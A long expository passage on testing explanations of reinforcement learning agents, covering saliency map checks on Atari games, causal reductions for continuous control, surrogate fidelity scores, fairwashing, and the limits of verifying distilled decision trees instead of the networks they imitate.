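The paper's text reports that only one of the four correlations for object masking is statistically significant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. After the agent died, they held its reward constant and set the saliency to zero, so an early death alone would change both series.

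The experiment shows that the intensity of saliency on the score is a poor guide to how the score affects play. The map was right that the score matters, though, because changing only the displayed number changed the agent's results. The reason is still unknown. The agent might use the score to choose its route, or any unfamiliar picture might confuse it. Making an equally strange change elsewhere on the screen would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing the agent's routes, which total reward doesn't show.

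### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify close enemies and avoid them. To check, they first recorded the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. With object masking, distance and saliency were clearly statistically related for two enemies, but in opposite directions.

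They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The correlations between distance and object saliency were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant, so the claim failed this second test too.

In the results for blurred patches, all five enemies had somewhat higher saliency when they were close during ordinary play, although the paper's summary reports no correlation. The correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant relationship, and it was weaker (−0.13). Someone watching these maps could have noticed a real pattern and still been wrong about its cause. For example, enemies may tend to come close in parts of the board that are salient anyway.

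None of this shows that the agent ignores enemies, because the experiment didn't measure whether the agent turns away from them, as the claim says it does. An engineer could test this by putting an enemy two steps ahead of the player and comparing the agent's action with its action in the same state without the enemy.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but don't explain it. Their evidence shows that a convincing claim can fail the first time it is tested, but it comes from two games and one training algorithm, so it can't show how often such claims are false.

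### A later test that measured behaviour

The attention study by Beylier and colleagues, which averages saliency over objects, takes up this criticism and follows its averages with behavioural tests. For Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − original reward) / original reward

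A value of −1 means the agent lost all its reward. In the control tests, the score display and the wall above the bricks were recoloured, which changed a similar number of pixels.

| Training algorithm | Share of saliency on the bricks | Δr, bricks recoloured | Δr, score or wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN | about 60% | close to −1 | about 0 |
| A2C and PPO | about 20% | about 0 | about 0 |

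The averages correctly indicated which agents would fail. The controls rule out the explanation that DQN agents fail after any change of colour. The result shows that the DQN agents rely on the bricks' familiar colour, and that 20% of the saliency can fall on an object whose colour the agent doesn't need. But recolouring is what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, since every brick stays where it was, so the result doesn't test whether any of the agents aim at gaps.

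A second test used Pong with two balls. Some agents had trained with a second ball that earned nothing, and others with one that earned a reward each time it bounced off their paddle. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, the agents mostly chose the ball with the higher saliency. They did the same after the researchers swapped the balls' colours, so colour didn't explain the choice. The agents that had trained with the unrewarded ball still played it sometimes, as its saliency had suggested.

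These claims differ from the ones Atrey and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Beylier and colleagues compared broad averages across groups of agents, while the tunnel claim is an interpretation of one bright region in terms of a strategy, which goes much further beyond what a map measures.

### Whether the map depends on the network

When a claim fails, the map may have been wrong or the person may have misread it. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that experiments like the one on tunnels can't distinguish these cases. They therefore tested the maps themselves, using five methods that alter the image and agents that play four Atari games.

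Their first check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones:

1. Make a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the output layer and make a new map for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

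A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. If it hardly changes, it mostly reflects the image, for example by tracing the edges of objects.

Over 1,000 states of each game, most of the methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, the well-known method that blurs one patch of the screen at a time. Its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on which action the agent takes. (LIME also had high similarity on one of three measures, probably because its maps always have edges in the same places.)

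The cause was the formula. Noise Sensitivity adds up the squared changes in the Q-values of all actions:

S = ½ Σ [ Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) ]², summed over the actions a, where s′ is the blurred image

When the researchers measured only the Q-value of the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. A short calculation suggests why the sum S is insensitive to those weights. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer, and let the output layer have k rows of independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ². S then averages ½kσ²‖Δh‖². Maps made with a random output layer therefore still highlight the patches that change the hidden layer most, and maps made with the trained layer may highlight many of the same ones.

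### What question the map answers

A map can depend on the weights and still answer a different question from the one the engineer has in mind. Suppose the warehouse robot also knows how much time is left in its shift, and she hides one feature at a time in a routine state:

| Hidden feature | Q(go) | Q(stop) | Q(charge) | Action | S | Change in Q(go) | Change in advantage of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
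| None | 10 | 9 | 8 | go | – | – | – |
| Time left | 7 | 6 | 5 | go | 13.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Range reading | 10 | 11 | 8 | stop | 2 | 0 | −0.67 |

The advantage is an action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. Hiding the time left lowers every Q-value equally, so it changes the robot's expected return but not its action. Hiding the range reading changes the action. Only the last column shows that the range reading is the feature that matters for the choice.

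Huber and colleagues found this difference in real agents. In Pac-Man, most of their methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, which indicates how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move. SARFA, a method designed to isolate the chosen action, didn't highlight it in any of the maps they examined.

The second check starts with a completely obscured image and reveals the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time. If the saliency map is right, the network's output should rise quickly. The table gives the average area under the resulting curve for Q-values in Pac-Man, where higher is better. The occlusion method covers one small square at a time.

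| Saliency map | Image obscured with black | Image obscured with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version did very well on one test and worse than a random map on the other. Pac-Man's background is black, so covering an object with a black square is roughly like deleting it, and the first map therefore shows which objects' presence matters. None of the five methods did well in every variant of the test. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to first decide which question they want to answer, and warn against adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable.

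Randomising the weights can rule out a method but can't establish that its maps are right. A method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would pass, because new weights would give new patterns. The evidence against particular methods is also disputed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, acts like an edge detector. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, reject this for Atari agents. Their maps changed with how well the agent was trained and exposed two programming mistakes in a network that scored over 3,000 points. The mistakes were in the part that estimates the value of a state, where the gradients were strong but chaotic. This shows that the maps contain information about the network, and finding mistakes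 is the kind of exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

### Building the account from interventions

Instead of forming a claim first and testing it afterwards, an engineer can make many small interventions and look for a simple description of their effects. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for agents with continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. Their method has four steps:

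1. Run the policy, and add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out.
2. Record the states, actions, shifts and rewards.
3. Learn one function that condenses a whole run into a single number Z, and another that condenses all its shifts into a single number J.
4. Choose these functions so that J predicts how the shifts change Z, and Z predicts the return Y.

The simplified model has one cause and one effect:

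Z = Z₀ + J and Y = αZ + noise

where Z₀ is the value of Z without any shifts. The main requirement is interventional consistency. Shifting the actions and then condensing the run should give the same distribution of Z and Y as condensing the ordinary runs and then adding J.

In an invented example, the engineer shifts a robot's speed at three moments by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, and its average return changes by −2δ₁ + 4δ₃. With α = 1, the reduction is J = −2δ₁ + 4δ₃. Slowing down by 1 at the first moment gives J = 2, and so does speeding up by 0.5 at the third. The simplified model therefore predicts the same average gain for both, a prediction she can check in new runs. It also predicts that changing the speed at the second moment doesn't affect the average return.

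To keep the result readable, Kekić and colleagues build Z as a sum of contributions, one for each feature at each time step. They can then chart, for each feature, which values at which times go with high or low returns. A chart of the shifts shows which changes to the actions would help.

### What the reductions found

The researchers first tested the method on ten artificial systems whose correct reductions they knew, and it recovered them. They then applied it to two policies that swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The first policy did better when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. This was surprising because the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random. A direct comparison of average rewards from the two sides confirmed the difference. An earlier, linear version of the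 method had not detected it.

For the second policy, the charts indicated that a more negative torque would raise the return. The recorded runs showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then drove it through a full turn to bring it back up.

The third policy controlled a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The arm got high returns when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low returns when it swung forward too early. It also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

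These are general statements about when a policy succeeds, and they come from the whole run rather than an average over single decisions. They don't explain why the network chose its actions. For instance, the pendulum charts show that one direction of swing works better, but not which inputs make the network handle the two directions differently.

### What the reductions assume

Kekić and colleagues prove that an exactly consistent reduction is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, under certain conditions. Random influences must add to the system's variables, those on the states and actions must be independent of those on the rewards, and their distribution must meet a technical condition. Z must have some effect on the return, and the consistency must hold for every possible set of shifts. Kekić and colleagues also prove that exact reductions exist for a narrower class of systems.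 Neither proof shows that the pendulum or the table tennis robot belongs to these classes, and in practice the method finds only an approximate reduction from a limited set of shifts. The researchers suspect that many reductions can fit equally well if the shifts cover only part of the possible range. To reduce this risk, they add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve.

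The readable version also has no term for a combination of features, because Z is a sum of separate contributions. For example, if high speed is good near the left wall and bad near the right one, and both positions are equally common, the contributions for speed and position could both be flat.

The shifts also apply only to actions. The charts for states show which states go with high returns, but these relationships may not be causal. A causal reading is safer for the pendulum's starting side, which the simulator chose at random, than for the position of the robot's arm, which depends on the policy's earlier actions and on the ball. To test whether an early swing itself causes misses, an engineer would have to make the arm swing early at balls it normally hits back.

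If the shifts are too small, their effect disappears in the ordinary variation between runs, and if they are too large, the agent no longer behaves like the policy to be explained. Kekić and colleagues chose the size at which performance just began to drop. A robot that can only go, stop or charge has no numerical action to shift. For such policies, they suggest shifting the quantities from which the policy draws its actions.

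The method also needs a lot of data. For each policy, the researchers drew 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. For one pendulum policy, this came to 2 billion steps, compared with the 1 million used to train it. Collecting the table tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor time. Checking a finding takes far less data, since an engineer who already suspects that a pendulum policy is worse on one side can run it a few hundred times from each side and compare the returns.

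## Judging whether the account holds for the original policy

An intervention tests one claim at a time. To judge a whole account, such as a tree or a list of rules, researchers usually score how well it predicts what the original policy does. They use several scores, and an account can do well on one and badly on another.

### Action agreement

The most common score is the share of states in which the account gives the same action as the policy:

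agreement = (1/N) Σ [ 1 if the account's action in s is π(s), otherwise 0 ]

Qian and colleagues score their trees and regressions this way. The score depends on which states are included in the sum. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that these can differ from the states used to fit the surrogate, so "98% fidelity" means little without a description of the test states.

Suppose the engineer describes the warehouse robot with the rule "It charges when the battery is low and otherwise goes." The rule matches the robot's action in 980 of the 1,000 visited states, but it is wrong in all 20 states where an obstacle is close, which matter most.

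The 98% is also less impressive than it looks, because "it always goes" would agree with the policy in 90% of states. Compared with that baseline, the rule removes 80% of the errors (1 − 2/10). Separate scores for each action are more informative, at 100% for "go", 100% for "charge" and 0% for "stop". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* breaks down its activation rates by action for a similar reason.

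*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found a comparable gap in models that predict numbers. Some surrogates closely matched a neural network but lacked its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on it directly.

Small error rates also add up over a run. At 98% agreement, a run of 200 steps contains four disagreements on average. If they are independent, the chance of a run without any is

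0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%. But the robot's disagreements come in clusters. If it meets an obstacle once every 200 steps on average and waits four steps each time, the expected number is still four, but about 37% of runs contain no obstacle and therefore no disagreement. An engineer who checks the rule on a single run could easily see it hold throughout.

### Four other scores

The table applies five scores to the rule that ignores obstacles.

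| Score | Result for this rule | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 98% | Rare decisions, however costly |
| Agreement weighted by importance | 57% | Decisions whose stakes the network underestimates |
| Return when the rule controls the robot | 100 points lost at the first obstacle | Different behaviour that earns as much |
| Agreement on shifted states | 80% if obstacles are ten times as common | Changes that nobody tested |
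| People's predictions from the rule | 0 of 20 right near obstacles, if they trust it | Whether people used the account or common sense |

The weighted score weights each state by its importance. The rule gets 2,600 of 4,600 points, or 57%. A rule that stops for obstacles but never charges gets 83%, despite its lower agreement. However, the weights depend on the network's Q-values. If the network estimated a return of 0 instead of −90 for driving towards an obstacle, the robot would still stop, because stopping has a Q-value of 10, but the importance of these states would fall from 100 to 10. The rule's weighted score would rise to 93%, although neither the rule nor the robot's behaviour had changed.

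Return avoids this problem because it comes from the environment. But it only measures how well the surrogate performs, and two policies can perform equally well in different ways. In the study by Lage and colleagues, one simulated viewer predicted few of the HIV agent's actions correctly, yet the policy it inferred achieved almost as high a return as the agent's. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a tree balanced a pole for as long as the network it imitated, but did so by rapidly switching the direction of the force.

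A test on people has to ask them about the original agent. Qian and colleagues asked about the tree instead. Their Road Runner tree had 54.7% agreement with its agent, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would mispredict the agent almost half the time. Lage and colleagues did ask about the agent, and they chose test states in which each of its actions was equally common. On states chosen this way, the warehouse rule would score 67%, not 98%. The test also needs a control group that hasn't seen the account, because most people would guess that a warehouse robot stops for obstacles.

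### Equal return without equal reasons

These scores can differ widely, as a study of a simulated power grid shows. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to prevent overloads by changing how parts of the grid are connected. They then distilled it into both a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees.

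| | Network | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network's most likely action | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Mean reward | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes that lasted the full three weeks, out of 100 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The tree and the forest differ by 15 percentage points in agreement but earn nearly the same reward, about 23% more than the network. A prediction based on the tree would greatly overestimate how often the network keeps the grid running for three weeks.

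Even the tree's 78.3% is probably due mostly to one action. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the training samples. If the test states are distributed similarly, states outside that leaf can contribute at most 10.4 percentage points, so the leaf's action must match the network's in at least 67.9% of all test states. Always predicting this action would then match the network more often than the forest does.

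Dmitruka and Freivalds also shuffled the values of each feature to see which ones the models relied on. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree and the forest relied mainly on how the grid was connected. They caution that such rankings are less reliable when features are correlated. Still, an operator who used the tree to understand the network's decisions would probably look at the wrong features.

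Two policies can have different attributions even if they behave identically. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. A verification program showed that 82 of them behaved identically in every state they could reach, but the ranking of features by average gradient differed among them.

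The 21 rankings that the paper prints differ modestly. The same four features take the top four places in all of them, in varying order. The researchers then took five of the 82 networks, each with a different ranking, and gave the taxi more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing them all.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
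| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

An account that described network A perfectly on five jobs would describe network B equally well, even though one always fails at seven jobs and the other always succeeds. Agreement on shifted states therefore needs its own test. The experiment doesn't show that the feature rankings predicted which networks would fail, because it doesn't compare networks that shared a ranking.

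In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time to see which sentences affected each model's answer. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the question right. For one pair, the figure for confidence dropped from 66% across all questions to 42% among those whose correct answer was yes and 35% among those whose correct answer was no. These models were not trained to imitate each other, so the figures may not apply to distilled surrogates.

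### Surrogates that change when refitted

Two surrogates of the same policy can also disagree because of chance differences in their training data. This matters most for decision trees, the subject of 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured the effect with classifiers for medical data. They kept the original model fixed, generated 1,000 artificial cases, labelled them with the model's predictions and fitted a decision tree of depth 3. They repeated this 100 times and counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places.

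| Dataset | Most common tree, 1,000 cases | Most common tree, up to 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays | 44% of repetitions | 100% |
| Breast cell samples | 11% of repetitions | 94% |

For the X-rays, the two most common trees split first on whether a growth had an irregular shape, while the next two split first on whether its edge was sharply defined. A doctor who read only one tree could be misled about which feature matters most in the model. Some differences are harmless, however. For example, several of the trees for cell samples swapped radius and perimeter, which measure almost the same thing.

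Their method increases the number of cases until a repetition would probably produce the same tree. If d is the observed difference in average error between the two best trees, and σ² is the variance of that difference across single cases, the number of cases has to exceed

n = 2z²σ² / d²

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of picking the other tree. Suppose that exactly one of the two trees is right in 5% of states. If their agreement with the policy differs by 1 percentage point, the engineer needs about 2,700 independent states. If it differs by 0.1 points, she needs about 270,000.

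Measuring a tree's fidelity doesn't show whether its structure would change if it were built again. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) limited the artificial cases for each split to 10,000, 100,000 or a million. The trees agreed with the original model about 95% of the time at every limit, but only at a million did all 100 repetitions produce the same structure.

An engineer can check for this by refitting her tree on several independent sets of runs and reporting only the splits that recur. But a stable tree can still be wrong, because more runs of the same kind can't separate cues that always occur together, such as the aisle and the pallets. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) explains that, for copied models in general, only the queried examples constrain the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026)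 describes the same ambiguity in engineering, where equally accurate surrogates can suggest conflicting physical explanations.

### Accounts built to mislead

Someone who wants a policy to look better than it is can exploit this freedom. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced an explanation that mentioned neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw its actual rules.

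They also prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. If other features together reveal a person's race, a rule based on those features can reproduce every decision of a classifier that uses race. Similarly, a supplier could write "It stops when the range sensor detects an obstacle" about a robot that stops only because it recognises the aisle. If the log records pallets only in that aisle, and never an empty stretch of it, the sentence fits every recorded decision, and only an intervention such as moving the pallet can show that it is wrong.

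Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested how much fidelity such explanations lose. Their surrogates showed less than half of the original model's unfairness, measured as a difference between two groups of people. Fidelity still exceeded 92% for a model that predicts income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data the researchers did not use to build the surrogate, so the usual check on held-out data would not catch the manipulation.

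These scores are so high because a surrogate can halve the gap between two groups by changing only a few predictions. Suppose a model gives a favourable prediction 17 percentage points more often to one of two equally large groups. A surrogate can halve that gap by changing the prediction for 8.5% of one group, or 4.25% of everyone.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose looking at the whole range of surrogates that reach a given fidelity. For the warehouse robot, the accounts with at least 98% agreement include one in which the robot stops for every obstacle and one in which it never does. Agreement of 98% is therefore no evidence of whether the robot stops for obstacles, even if nobody intended to mislead.

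### Proofs about a surrogate

A program can prove things about a tree that it can't easily prove about a network, but a proof about the tree doesn't automatically hold for the network. The June 2026 study *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports enough detail to examine the inference from tree to network.

In its main experiment, five simulated drones exchange messages and try to reach three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. The researchers trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. With about 1,800 internal nodes, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out pairs. Increasing the number of nodes to about 4,200 raised agreement only to 98.3%. A verification program then calculated how likely various events were in a model based on the trees. This model met 16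 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. Its probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

The paper also gives a bound for the network. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, then

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + Hε

An episode can turn out differently only after the tree and the network first disagree, and the probability of at least one disagreement is at most Hε. With 200 decisions per episode and a disagreement rate of 0.021 per decision, Hε is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Hε is also too low a bound for a team. If each of five trees can disagree with its network, the sum rises to 21.

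The bound keeps the collision risk below 1% only if Hε is at most 0.007. Even for a single tree, this allows only one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions. The held-out set is too small to establish such a rate, because zero disagreements in 20,000 independent decisions would still be compatible with a rate of 0.015%, and thus an Hε of 0.03. To establish it, the engineer would need about 86,000 independent decisions with no disagreements.

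The researchers therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Event | Trees | Networks | Difference (points) | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Keeping a safe distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| Reaching at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
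| Reaching all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

All the differences are larger than the sampling error, so the networks and the verified model do behave differently. But the safety figures are close, and none of the six verdicts changes. One likely reason is that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. Those still amount to about 0.3 per drone in a full episode, so most of them must have been harmless.

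The evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, not the proof. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes show that the networks' collision rate is well below 1% in this simulator, and the researchers could have found this without the trees. Both results assume that the drones start at random positions. Drones that all took off from the same corner would require a new analysis.

The proof also depends on approximations. The program checks two drones at a time, estimates how the others behave from 1,000 recorded episodes, and adds up the collision risks of all pairs. The paper gives an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones make 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points, which is more than the 1% limit.

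A property proved of a tree holds for the network only if a separate argument bounds the effect of their disagreements. Otherwise, the network can break a rule that its tree obeys, just as the Pong tree had a fault that its network didn't share. The engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the tree instead of the network, although in the drone task she would give up some performance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker make the same distinction for explanations. If a tree makes the decisions, its branches explain them even if chance helped to shape it, but a tree meant to explain another model has to be reproducible.

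For some tasks, she can verify the network directly. The program that Gross and colleagues used starts from the initial state, gets the network's action, and adds every state that action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, then calculates the exact probability of success. This method doesn't need a surrogate, but it does need a complete model of the environment and a manageable number of reachable states. The full taxi model had 72,064 states.

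### A checklist for readers

A reader of a global account can ask for five things. The last column gives invented answers for the account "The robot charges when its battery is low, stops when an obstacle is close, and otherwise goes."

| Item | What to ask | Example of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | Whose runs do the states come from, how many separate runs are there, and which situations are missing? | 1,000 decisions from 20 of the robot's own runs in one warehouse. None combines a low battery with a close obstacle. |
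| Local method | Which explanations is the account built on, what do they explain, and how do they treat missing features? | Shapley values for the probability of "go", with missing features filled in from matching visited states. |
| Score | How well does the account predict the original policy on new runs, for each action and compared with a simple rule? | Go 903 of 903, charge 76 of 76, stop 19 of 21. "Always go" would be right in 90.3% of cases. |
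| Tests that could have failed | Which predictions did someone check by changing the situation, and what result would have refuted them? | A pallet placed in 20 unfamiliar positions. Driving on would have refuted the rule, and the robot stopped 18 times. |
| Known exceptions | Where does the account fail, and does any proof apply to the policy in use? | The robot drove on twice when the pallet was wrapped in clear film. The proof of safe braking covers only the tree, and the network is in use. |
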